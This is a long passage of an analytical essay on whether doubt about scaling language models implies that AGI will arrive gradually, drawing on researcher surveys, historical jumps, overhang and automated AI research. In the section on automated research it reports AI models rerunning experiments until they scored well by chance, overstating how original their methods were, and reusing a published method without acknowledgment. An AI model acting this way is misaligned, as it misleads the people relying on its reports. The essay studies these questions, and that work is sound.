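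A smaller survey got a similar result with different wording. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Only 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Some of the other 73 percent were neutral rather than opposed. AI safety researchers were more inclined to agree than academics or engineers, but the survey included only about ten safety researchers.

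Both surveys came out in early 2025, before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so fewer researchers may doubt current methods now.

Researchers can also misjudge what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people who study how computers process language, about 5 percent of the active authors in the field. A large majority rejected the claim that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues accepted it. A general impression that most skeptics are gradualists could therefore be wrong too.

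### What they expect after human-level AI

The best evidence on speed comes from AI Impacts, the group that searched history for sudden doublings of output. In October 2023 it emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, or 15 percent of the working addresses. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine "high-level machine intelligence," meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than AGI because it includes physical work.

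About 300 people answered each question about what would happen next. The table gives the median probabilities.

| After high-level machine intelligence | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people | 10% | 60% |

Three of these four medians are the same as in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and the fourth has risen from 50 to 60 percent. The typical researcher therefore thinks a jump within two years is unlikely but possible, and expects AI to become vastly better than people somewhat later, if at all.

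Another question in the survey, taken alone, seems to give a different picture, in which researchers are evenly divided over an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues described the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent.

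But the answers are compatible. If explosive progress were equally likely to begin in any year, a 20 percent chance within two years would imply this chance within five:

1 − 0.8^(5/2) ≈ 0.43

That is within the range the median respondent chose. Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking about five years instead of two. A survey that offered only "sudden" and "gradual" as answers would also misrepresent researchers who expect a takeoff of three or four years.

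Wording changes the expected dates even more. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have an even chance of existing, and their answers averaged 17 years. Others estimated the chance that it would exist by certain dates, and their answers implied an even chance after 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines could do every occupation, the forecast was 2116, even though an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks.

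The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel of AI experts and superforecasters had a different wording problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually say that each description fitted best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. That answer could come from an expert who was certain that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" or from one who saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would. The institute corrected its description of the result after critics pointed this out. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) also objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left no suitable choice for a skeptic who expected much less.

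The panel's newest published forecasts of AGI are about timelines. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists answered in April and May. AGI here means AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median date if that happened. Together these imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050:

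0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median date of 2047. The experts' date is close to what Müller and Bostrom found a decade earlier in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when the median expert saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. We can't infer from these dates how long takeoff would last.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute designed questions around the idea that AI's help with AI research could cause an explosion of capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of things that such an explosion might affect, including hiring and the value of AI companies. The median expert expected the top AI companies to be worth $32 million per employee by the end of 2040, up from $14.2 million. That growth of between 5 and 6 percent a year is hard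 to reconcile with an explosion in the 2030s. But we can infer little from it about an explosion after 2040, when most of these experts expect AGI.

Researchers' forecasts have also been much too slow. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to reach 33 percent on very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. In 2023, the researchers in AI Impacts' survey thought AI was 27 years from solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and Alpöge and Claude's proof, which Williams reported, came three years after the survey. Surveys can show how common an opinion is, but a majority of AI researchers can easily be wrong about how fast AI will improve.

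### Looking for both answers in the same people

Field examined which opinions went together in his survey and found two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Respondents in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

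Neither cluster's defining beliefs included doubt about existing paradigms, and none of Field's nine statements was about the speed of takeoff. The clusters were also fairly loose, because Field connected any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25. At that level, one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. So we can't assume that somebody who sees AI as a tool doubts scaling or expects AGI to arrive gradually.

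Most of the language researchers in the 2022 survey doubted that scaling would solve every important problem, but a large majority also thought that automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because both majorities were large, many researchers must have held both views. However, Michael and colleagues asked only about the size of the change, not its speed, and the Industrial Revolution took generations.

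Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, came closest to asking the same people both questions. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often thought conceptual breakthroughs were missing, and they were more skeptical of explosive growth.

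This looks like the combination that LeCun and Marcus represent, but a pattern in a group needn't hold for each person in it. Suppose that six of the nine academics thought breakthroughs were missing and six doubted explosive growth. At least three must have held both opinions, but the other three who thought breakthroughs were missing might have expected explosive growth once somebody made them. Some individuals' answers also differed from their group's pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing a doctoral student's work, and a scientist at a leading AI company expected gradual change.

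Many interviewees doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, and the limit they mentioned most often was computing power. That limit would matter much less if the method that replaces language models needed only a few chips, as Byrnes expects. Field and colleagues chose their interviewees partly through personal contacts and don't claim to have measured what AI researchers in general believe.

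### What a two-question survey would settle

We can get a rough lower limit by combining two surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers AI Impacts' 2016 survey, gives the spread of answers about AI becoming vastly better than people within two years. The middle half ranged from 1 to 25 percent, so about three-quarters of respondents gave a chance of 25 percent or less. Suppose this still holds and that 76 percent of the same researchers doubt scaling. Out of 100 researchers, at most 25 would consider a jump more likely than that. Even if all 25 were among the 76 skeptics, 51 skeptics would remain:

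51 / 76 ≈ 67 percent

On these assumptions, at least two-thirds of skeptics think a jump within two years after high-level machine intelligence is fairly unlikely. But the two surveys were about nine years apart and reached different people. Also, someone who thinks a jump is unlikely at that stage may not expect AGI to arrive gradually. They might expect AI to become superhuman at intellectual work within months but take decades to learn physical work such as plumbing. They could still rate a jump as very unlikely, because the two years start only when machines can do every task.

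The claim that most scaling skeptics expect a gradual arrival rests mainly on what well-known skeptics have said in public. Skeptics who expect a sudden arrival may be more common than these statements suggest. Some academics told Field and colleagues that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage a researcher's reputation, and Byrnes deliberately leaves out parts of his argument.

Two questions to the same researchers would give a much better answer:

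1. How likely is it that language models, scaled up and modestly refined, will become AGI?
2. Once AI is clearly relevant to AGI, how likely is it to take less than two years, two to ten years, or more than ten years to far exceed human ability?

The first question would need examples of modest refinements, and the second should apply to whatever kind of AI reaches AGI. Half the respondents should see the questions in the opposite order, in case answering one affects their answer to the other.

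Reporting the answers of people who think scaling is enough would also be important. The table shows two invented results for 100 researchers, 76 of them skeptics.

| | Skeptics expecting gradual arrival | Others expecting gradual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 61 of 76 (80%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Strong link | 61 of 76 (80%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

Most skeptics are gradualists in both rows. In the first row, nearly everyone else is too, and gradualism is unrelated to doubt about scaling. AI Impacts' results make the first row plausible, because its typical respondent thought a jump within two years unlikely.

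The survey wouldn't have to be large. With 300 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between skeptics and others would be about 12 percentage points. AI Impacts already gets about 300 answers to each of its questions on speed, so it could include this pair in its next survey. It would only have to give both questions to the same 300 people, instead of assigning questions at random as it usually does.

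## What past breakthroughs and automated research suggest about a missing idea

We can't learn from surveys of researchers how fast AI will improve after a breakthrough, especially when their forecasts have been so poor. Two other kinds of evidence don't rely on forecasts. The first is how suddenly past breakthroughs in other technologies took effect, which we can measure. The second is the results from AI companies that have begun to use AI in their own research, which help show whether AI could find the missing idea itself and how quickly developers would improve on it afterwards.

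### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, including the height of the tallest building and the power of explosives. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how the group measured them. It extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then asked how many years of progress at the old rate a new record was worth. For a straight line:

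size of jump in years = (new record − record the trend predicted) / old progress per year

For an exponential trend, the same calculation counts doublings. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, which is one doubling every 500 years. An early nuclear weapon was about 4,500 times as powerful:

log₂(4,500 / 2) × 500 years ≈ 5,600 years of progress

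A straight line would instead give about 3 million years. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump either way, but the size of some other jumps depends on which curve we use. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

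AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. About a third of the trends it studied had at least one such jump. That overstates how often technologies jump, since the group chose many of the trends because it suspected a jump. A trend had only a 0.1 percent chance of a jump this large in an average year, but these jumps accounted for 14 percent of the average trend's total progress.

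AGI could arrive suddenly with a far smaller jump than those counted in the 0.1 percent figure, which a gradualist might cite against a sudden arrival. If a takeoff that would last ten years at the ordinary pace lasts two, AI ends up eight years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, so it wouldn't count that takeoff even among its smaller jumps.

The causes of the jumps are more informative than their rate. Planes first flew in 1903 and got faster every year, but they didn't have the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. The first nonstop flight was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. The record jumped suddenly, even though planes had been improving for sixteen years.

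Byrnes expects something similar, with the new kind of AI improving while language models still do all the useful work. On-the-job learning might also have to pass a threshold before it is useful. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined an AI that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person, needing 500 demonstrations of a task instead of five, and said nobody would want to employ it. If the commenter is right, Patel is wrong to expect years of clumsy but useful early versions, though researchers could still see the number of demonstrations needed fall.

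Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a closer match for a missing idea. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record rose gradually, and physicists thought their best theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers tried a ceramic instead of a metal alloy and reached about 30. The next year a related ceramic passed 90, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The new idea hardly improved the record at first, and the jump came about a year later.

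According to Grace, people seem not to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale. The skeptics' missing idea would likewise arrive when companies already had enormous data centers in which to try it. But nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. The first AGI could similarly be far more capable than earlier systems but too expensive to use widely, as Greenblatt expects.

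The best historical argument for gradual arrival is that large jumps were more common in trends about a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. Those 16 trends averaged two large jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.3. Engineers can build an enormous ship by sacrificing everything else, as with the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years. AGI has to be good at nearly all intellectual work, so it is harder to reach by pushing one feature to an extreme. However, a skeptic who thinks one missing ability holds back all the others might expect them to improve together.

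Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a large jump. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend set by earlier winners. This is some evidence that even a very important idea in AI may first appear as a modest improvement. But the contest had a short history, and recognizing images is only a small part of intelligence.

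### How long the transformer took to show its value

The transformer is the most recent design to replace its predecessor throughout language modeling. Before 2017, researchers mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary that loses details as the text grows longer. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier word in its working memory.

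In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling curves for the transformer and the LSTM, the standard recurrent network. The LSTM predicted words near the beginning of a passage about as well as the transformer did, but it fell behind on later words, where there was more preceding text to take into account.

Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Byrnes used in his estimate of algorithmic progress, compared how transformers and recurrent networks improved with more computing power, and found that the transformer's advantage kept growing. When they extended the curves to the largest models of 2023 and added other innovations, they could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, mostly from replacing recurrent networks with transformers. On small models, all the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain in total.

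Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one at 10^17 operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power:

| Operations used in training | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 2-fold |
| 10^21 | 32-fold |
| 10^25 | 512-fold |

A researcher with a small computer would see a useful improvement. A company with a large data center would see a revolution.

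So one idea did produce a very large gain, but it took years. Alexander notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. The next idea won't take as long, because the data centers already exist. If someone had invented the transformer in 2026, a company could have trained a very large one within months.

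Developers might still get some warning, because they can train several small models of different sizes and see how steeply the new method improves as size increases, much as OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance. The public wouldn't necessarily see those results. The 7,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues didn't train recurrent networks anywhere near the size of GPT-4.

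### Waiting for the next idea

Alexander's rule for how long the next such idea will take follows from assuming that today is a random moment between the transformer and the next equally important idea. The share of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The transformer is nine years old, so we will wait more than *t* further years only if those nine years are less than 9/(9 + *t*) of the whole wait. The chance of that is also 9/(9 + *t*).

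| Years from 2026 | Chance that the idea has arrived |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 75% |
| 81 | 90% |

The lower rows matter as much as the upper ones, because the rule gives a one-in-four chance of waiting less than three years and the same chance of waiting more than 27.

A rule this broad is hard to prove wrong, because neither a long wait nor a short one would be very surprising under it. In 1975, eight years after multilayer networks, which Alexander dates to 1967, the rule would have given a 19 percent chance that the next breakthrough was at least 35 years away, and deep learning arrived 35 years later. In 2016, six years after deep learning, it would have given a 14 percent chance of an equally important idea within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017.

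The estimate also depends on how important the missing idea is. If it is comparable to step-by-step reasoning, which dates from 2024, there is a 25 percent chance of finding it within eight months. If it is comparable to neural networks themselves, which are about 70 years old, there is a 25 percent chance of finding it within about 23 years. LeCun thinks several ideas are missing. If there were three, each as important as the transformer, the chance of finding all of them within nine years would be one in eight, even if researchers looked for them at the same time and finding one didn't depend on finding the others.

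Alexander thinks the rule is, if anything, too pessimistic, because the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast and AI will increasingly help them. The herding that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would reduce that benefit, because many of the extra researchers work on the same popular methods.

He also argues that a new paradigm wouldn't change the pace of progress much. In the past, new paradigms let scaling continue after an older method stopped turning extra computing power into better results. While language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk their money on something else. If the models stopped improving, he expects companies would spend a few confused months testing proposals they already had. One would work, and progress would resume from where it had stopped, at about the same rate.

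If he is right, a missing idea would cause neither a long delay nor a jump, so a scaling skeptic should expect roughly the same takeoff as someone who thinks language models will succeed.

But part of Alexander's argument makes a jump more likely. He expects companies to give a new method their existing computing power almost immediately. If the method used that power better than language models did, it would soon be well past the point where language models stopped improving. Grace also found that the rate of progress often changed. In 15 of the 38 trends, progress sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, but it doesn't suggest that breakthroughs usually leave the old trend in place.

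Alexander's forecast of a short delay also assumes that someone has already proposed the right idea. LeCun's JEPA and Chollet's program search already exist as proposals, and a company could test larger versions of them soon after language models stalled. But nobody has discovered the learning algorithm Byrnes has in mind. The gap from 1967 to 2010 in Alexander's own list shows that researchers can go decades without finding an idea as good as the one they need.

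### What AI contributes to AI research

The wait could be shorter if language models found the idea themselves, though Byrnes doubts that they will. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a small test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after it has learned to predict text. Human researchers had recently published such a method, SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen their paper.

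Sol's method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training, or 35 percent under a more generous assessment. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance. Their reports also overstated how original and useful the methods were, so a person had to check everything.

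SDPO is an improvement within the present paradigm. If these models couldn't match it, they were very unlikely to invent a replacement for language models. But one invention is a small sample, and Epoch chose a human method that had already succeeded. We don't know how many human teams would have failed with the same budget.

Newer models were probably trained on text about SDPO, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among them by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. So making the right idea work also takes skill, which these models partly lack.

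*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes two cases in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents completed all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Agents do better on tasks where success is easy to verify. According to the same post, many evaluations over the past year found that agents could make progress on AI research tasks like these. But improving a score is different from noticing that the whole field needs another approach.

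Even when there is a clear score to improve, one good idea can be worth many small changes. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a training method called Muon, an idea from human researchers, cut the time by 21 percent in the public contest to train the small language model nanoGPT as quickly as possible. Karpathy's agent needed 20 improvements to cut the time by 11 percent on a similar task. In another case, an AI wrote chip software that ran more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the task said its strategy was much like that of the best people, "but executed better."

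OpenAI has measured how its own researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did very little high-level planning.

OpenAI published newer figures in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without help:

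| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, researchers were also giving agents different tasks, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. The agents' abilities were very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for running finished models.

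OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. That suggests AI has started to contribute ideas as well as labor. But these ideas were for improving a language model, and the evidence comes from interviews inside a company that wants to automate research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, points out that nearly all the evidence on this subject depends on what companies choose to release.

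### Lambert's case that self-improvement loses force

Nathan Lambert, who formerly led the later training of the open Olmo language models, expects AI to speed up research without causing a fast takeoff. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are helping to build better models, but thinks friction will keep this process from becoming explosive and that progress will look more linear than exponential.

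Automated research needs a narrow goal, which is one source of friction. An agent can keep lowering a model's error without making the model more useful. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that much of the difficulty is in gaining the last few percent without damaging other abilities. During his doctorate, people had high hopes for software that would automatically find better network designs, but it never changed his job.

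He also expects diminishing returns from using more agents. Copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions, so 10,000 copies may all overlook the same idea. People also have to direct them. A researcher may get a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* agents and the rest can't be sped up, then:

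speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

| Share that agents can divide | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× |

If agents can divide 90 percent of the work among themselves, even an unlimited number of them can't make research more than ten times as fast. If they can divide 99 percent, the limit rises to a hundredfold. One of Lambert's readers at Interconnects asked whether the friction was fixed or just today's bottleneck, and Lambert's conclusion depends on the answer. If models learn to choose good experiments, some of the work he reserves for people will move to the agents.

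Lambert expects people with hundreds of agents to run out of tasks, but OpenAI's figures don't yet test this. In October, its agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher each day, which is far below the hundreds and close to the range where Lambert expects large gains.

Checking the results also takes work, and the amount grows as agents produce more. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Computer-checked proofs avoid this problem, but most AI research has no equivalent. Experiments also need chips, and Lambert doubts that company leaders will let agents use billions of dollars' worth of computing power as they like.

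Like Chollet, Lambert gives good reasons why better tools may not lead to runaway progress. His argument is strongest for research on language models, which is expensive and complicated. But a new method that needed only a few chips would avoid the competition for computing power. An AI that could learn on the job would also need less direction from people, so the missing idea might remove some of the friction he describes.

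Lambert says automation will make the industry much better at "hill climbing," or improving what it already has step by step. He worries automation won't produce the new paradigms needed for continual learning or world models. The tests so far mostly support him. But developers would also be hill climbing once somebody had found the missing idea, so AI could make takeoff much shorter even if it barely changed the wait for the idea.

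METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising about twice as fast as before, which gives a rough sense of how much AI could shorten a takeoff. If AI doubled the speed at which developers improved a new method, a takeoff that would have lasted three years would last a year and a half, which is short enough to count as sudden. But the benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks, and work on an unfamiliar method might speed up less. The newer models failed to match SDPO even after they had apparently read about it, which is a good reason to expect a smaller speedup.

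## Does doubt about scaling make a gradual arrival more likely?

AI that speeds up research could shorten a takeoff whether AGI comes from language models or from whatever replaces them. Doubt about scaling supports a gradual arrival only if a sudden one is less likely when scaling fails than when it works. Few of the critics compare the two cases, and most of the critics' reasons for expecting a gradual arrival have little to do with scaling.

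### What each critic's reason depends on

| | What is missing | One idea or many | Reason for gradual arrival | Does the reason need doubt about scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models, lasting memory, planning at several levels | Many | The parts take years to find and combine; rivals copy each advance | Partly |
| Marcus | Symbolic reasoning, structured knowledge, world models | Several | Engineering and real-world use take years | No |
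| Chollet | Efficient learning, through program synthesis | Mainly one | Bottlenecks slow every self-improving system | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not central to their argument | Not stated | Institutions change slowly | No |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, reliability, computer skills | Several | Each further nine of reliability takes as much work as the last | No |
| Patel | Continual learning | One, improved by degrees | Companies will sell poor versions years before good ones | Partly |
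| Byrnes | The brain's learning algorithm | One | None; he expects a sudden arrival | Yes, for a sudden arrival |

Of the gradualists' arguments, LeCun's most clearly depends on scaling failing. He expects gradual progress because engineers still have to find the parts on his list, and they would have none to find if scaling were enough. Patel's argument also assumes that something is missing, but the idea that bad versions come before good ones applies to nearly any technology. Byrnes relies on the failure of scaling more than any of the gradualists do, yet he expects AGI to arrive suddenly.

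Chollet's position is the hardest to reconcile with a gradual arrival. In a 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he rejected the view that developers could easily add the ability to adapt to new problems on top of a large model, saying of that ability, "It is everything." They discussed a small model by Jack Cole that retrained itself on each new puzzle and had scored 35 percent on ARC. Chollet said that without this retraining such a model would get only 1 or 2 percent. Other tricks contributed to the score, but the model is still an example of one missing ingredient greatly improving an existing kind of model.

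By March 2026 Chollet was suggesting on the Y Combinator Startup Podcast that AGI might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. If he is right, someone who understood what the program had to do could write it in a few months. His expectation of gradual progress then rests entirely on his claim about friction, which he stated more loosely than people tend to remember. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his conclusion that self-improving systems show "linear or sigmoidal improvement." A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with a steep middle, so this conclusion allows for a period of rapid progress.

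### The premise each critic has to add

The shortest version of the skeptics' inference is:

1. Language models, even scaled up and modestly refined, will not become AGI.
2. Therefore, AGI will arrive gradually.

This doesn't follow. The premise rules out one method, while the conclusion is about how fast a different method will improve. Each critic needs a further premise to connect them:

- LeCun: AGI needs several new parts, and each one makes AI visibly more useful as soon as researchers add it.
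- Marcus: Building a general hybrid will take years of engineering, and the last stages will be as slow as the early ones.
- Chollet: Bottlenecks will hold back AI research even if the effort going into it suddenly multiplies.
- Narayanan and Kapoor: AI can't become far more capable until institutions have put earlier versions to use.
- Karpathy: Many separate flaws remain, and fixing any one of them makes only a modest difference.
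- Patel: Poor versions of continual learning will be useful enough to sell for years before anyone reaches the human level.

Even without their doubts about scaling, Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect gradual change for the same reasons. So would Karpathy, whose list is mostly flaws in the present method.

LeCun and Patel do need the first premise, because they are describing how the missing pieces will arrive. Both also assume that an incomplete system will be useful. Byrnes accepts the first premise but denies this assumption, so he reaches the opposite conclusion.

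### Three common mistakes

AGI could take decades to arrive and still arrive suddenly, for example if researchers find the missing idea in 2050 and build superintelligence in 2051. People sometimes mistakenly infer that a late arrival will be gradual, because a long wait feels like slow progress.

Another mistake is to infer that AI's abilities will grow slowly because its effects will be slow. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people who expect society to change beyond recognition are imagining an entire economy that improves itself. Because so much of the economy moves at a human pace, the essay concludes that there will be no "hard takeoff," even with much better robots. That is a reasonable forecast about the economy, but the essay allows that models themselves may improve quickly, so its argument doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff in ability.

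It is also a mistake to infer that if one fast route to AGI fails, all of them will. In *AI 2027*, language models take over AI research and improve themselves. That route probably won't work if scaling fails. But AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven arguments for a sudden jump, including the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts found none of them convincing, but the failure of language models would not affect the strength of most of them.

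*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme form of AI self-improvement, in which growth heads toward infinity by a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly toward zero. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But ruling out infinite growth does little to rule out a sudden jump. Suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first four rounds take 22.5 months, and after that there are only twelve rounds a year. If each round doubles the AI's ability, it still becomes about 4,000 times more capable every year.

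### Chips pile up while the idea is missing

Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman asked in a talk what had been holding AI back, and argued that if AI came late, it would probably come suddenly. Sandberg described the talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If the obstacle is hardware, the first project to build human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power it can afford. It will run only a few copies, and further growth must wait for more chips. If the obstacle is software, chips will keep getting better during the search for the right idea, and whoever finds it can immediately run many copies, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg concluded that it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity," but most well-known scaling skeptics expect roughly that kind of singularity.

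For example, suppose the computing power a project can afford doubles every two years. If researchers find the idea just when one copy becomes affordable, they can run one copy. If they find it ten years later, they can run 32, and after twenty years they can run about 1,000.

Sandberg and Shulman thought a lack of ideas was more likely to hold back AI than a lack of computing power. Computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, without a comparable improvement in AI. They also thought researchers had to make some discoveries in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten. Since 2010, companies have gained much more from additional chips than this argument suggests. But scaling skeptics believe that additional chips will stop helping before AGI arrives, and that progress will then depend on new ideas. They therefore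 have more reason than anyone else to accept the argument.

People call this surplus an overhang, but they use the word in several ways, a problem raised in *taboo compute overhang*. One commenter there separated two meanings. Before AGI, there is an overhang if a new algorithm could reach AGI with less computing power than companies can already use. After AGI, there is an overhang if the first AGI is inefficient and could become much smarter on the same chips. A missing idea could produce both kinds of overhang.

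AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring the surplus in powers of ten:

overhang = log₁₀(largest training run possible / training run needed)

Companies will soon be able to use about 10^27 operations on one model, by Greenblatt's estimate. Byrnes thinks a human-level system will need 2 × 10^22, while Greenblatt's guess of a thousand human lifetimes comes to 3 × 10^26:

Byrnes: log₁₀(10^27 / (2 × 10^22)) ≈ 4.7

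Greenblatt: log₁₀(10^27 / (3 × 10^26)) ≈ 0.5

On Greenblatt's figures, there is hardly any surplus today. But if nobody found the method for twenty years and computing power doubled every two years, the surplus would grow a thousandfold, to about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The length of the wait matters most to people who think the new method will need a lot of computing power.

Sam Altman used this reasoning when he called short timelines with slow takeoff the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case in more detail, without fully endorsing it. It adds that the supply of chips could also jump, through a technical advance or a rush of investment, and that a few cautious companies could agree to slow down more easily now than a larger group could later.

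Some people went further and wanted AI companies to move as fast as possible, so that the smartest AI would always need most of the world's chips. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this as suicidal while nobody knows how to make such an AI safe. A scaling skeptic has another reason to reject it, which is that running language models on every available chip doesn't use up the surplus. The owners can switch those chips to a better method as soon as somebody finds one.

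### Data and knowledge pile up too

Companies are also collecting data that a later method could use. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to gather. It concludes that such limits would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If the missing idea comes after companies have spent twenty years recording how people work, much of that delay will already be over. If the idea is a way of learning from few examples, as Chollet hopes, the AI may not need most of the recordings.

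Byrnes expects scientific knowledge to pile up in the same way. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which nobody can fully use without understanding the basic algorithm. Once somebody understands it, he thinks developers who get stuck will be able to look up how the brain solves the problem. This is plausible for some problems, but many of those papers describe cells and chemistry, and translating them into useful software could be slow.

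### Why there might be little warning

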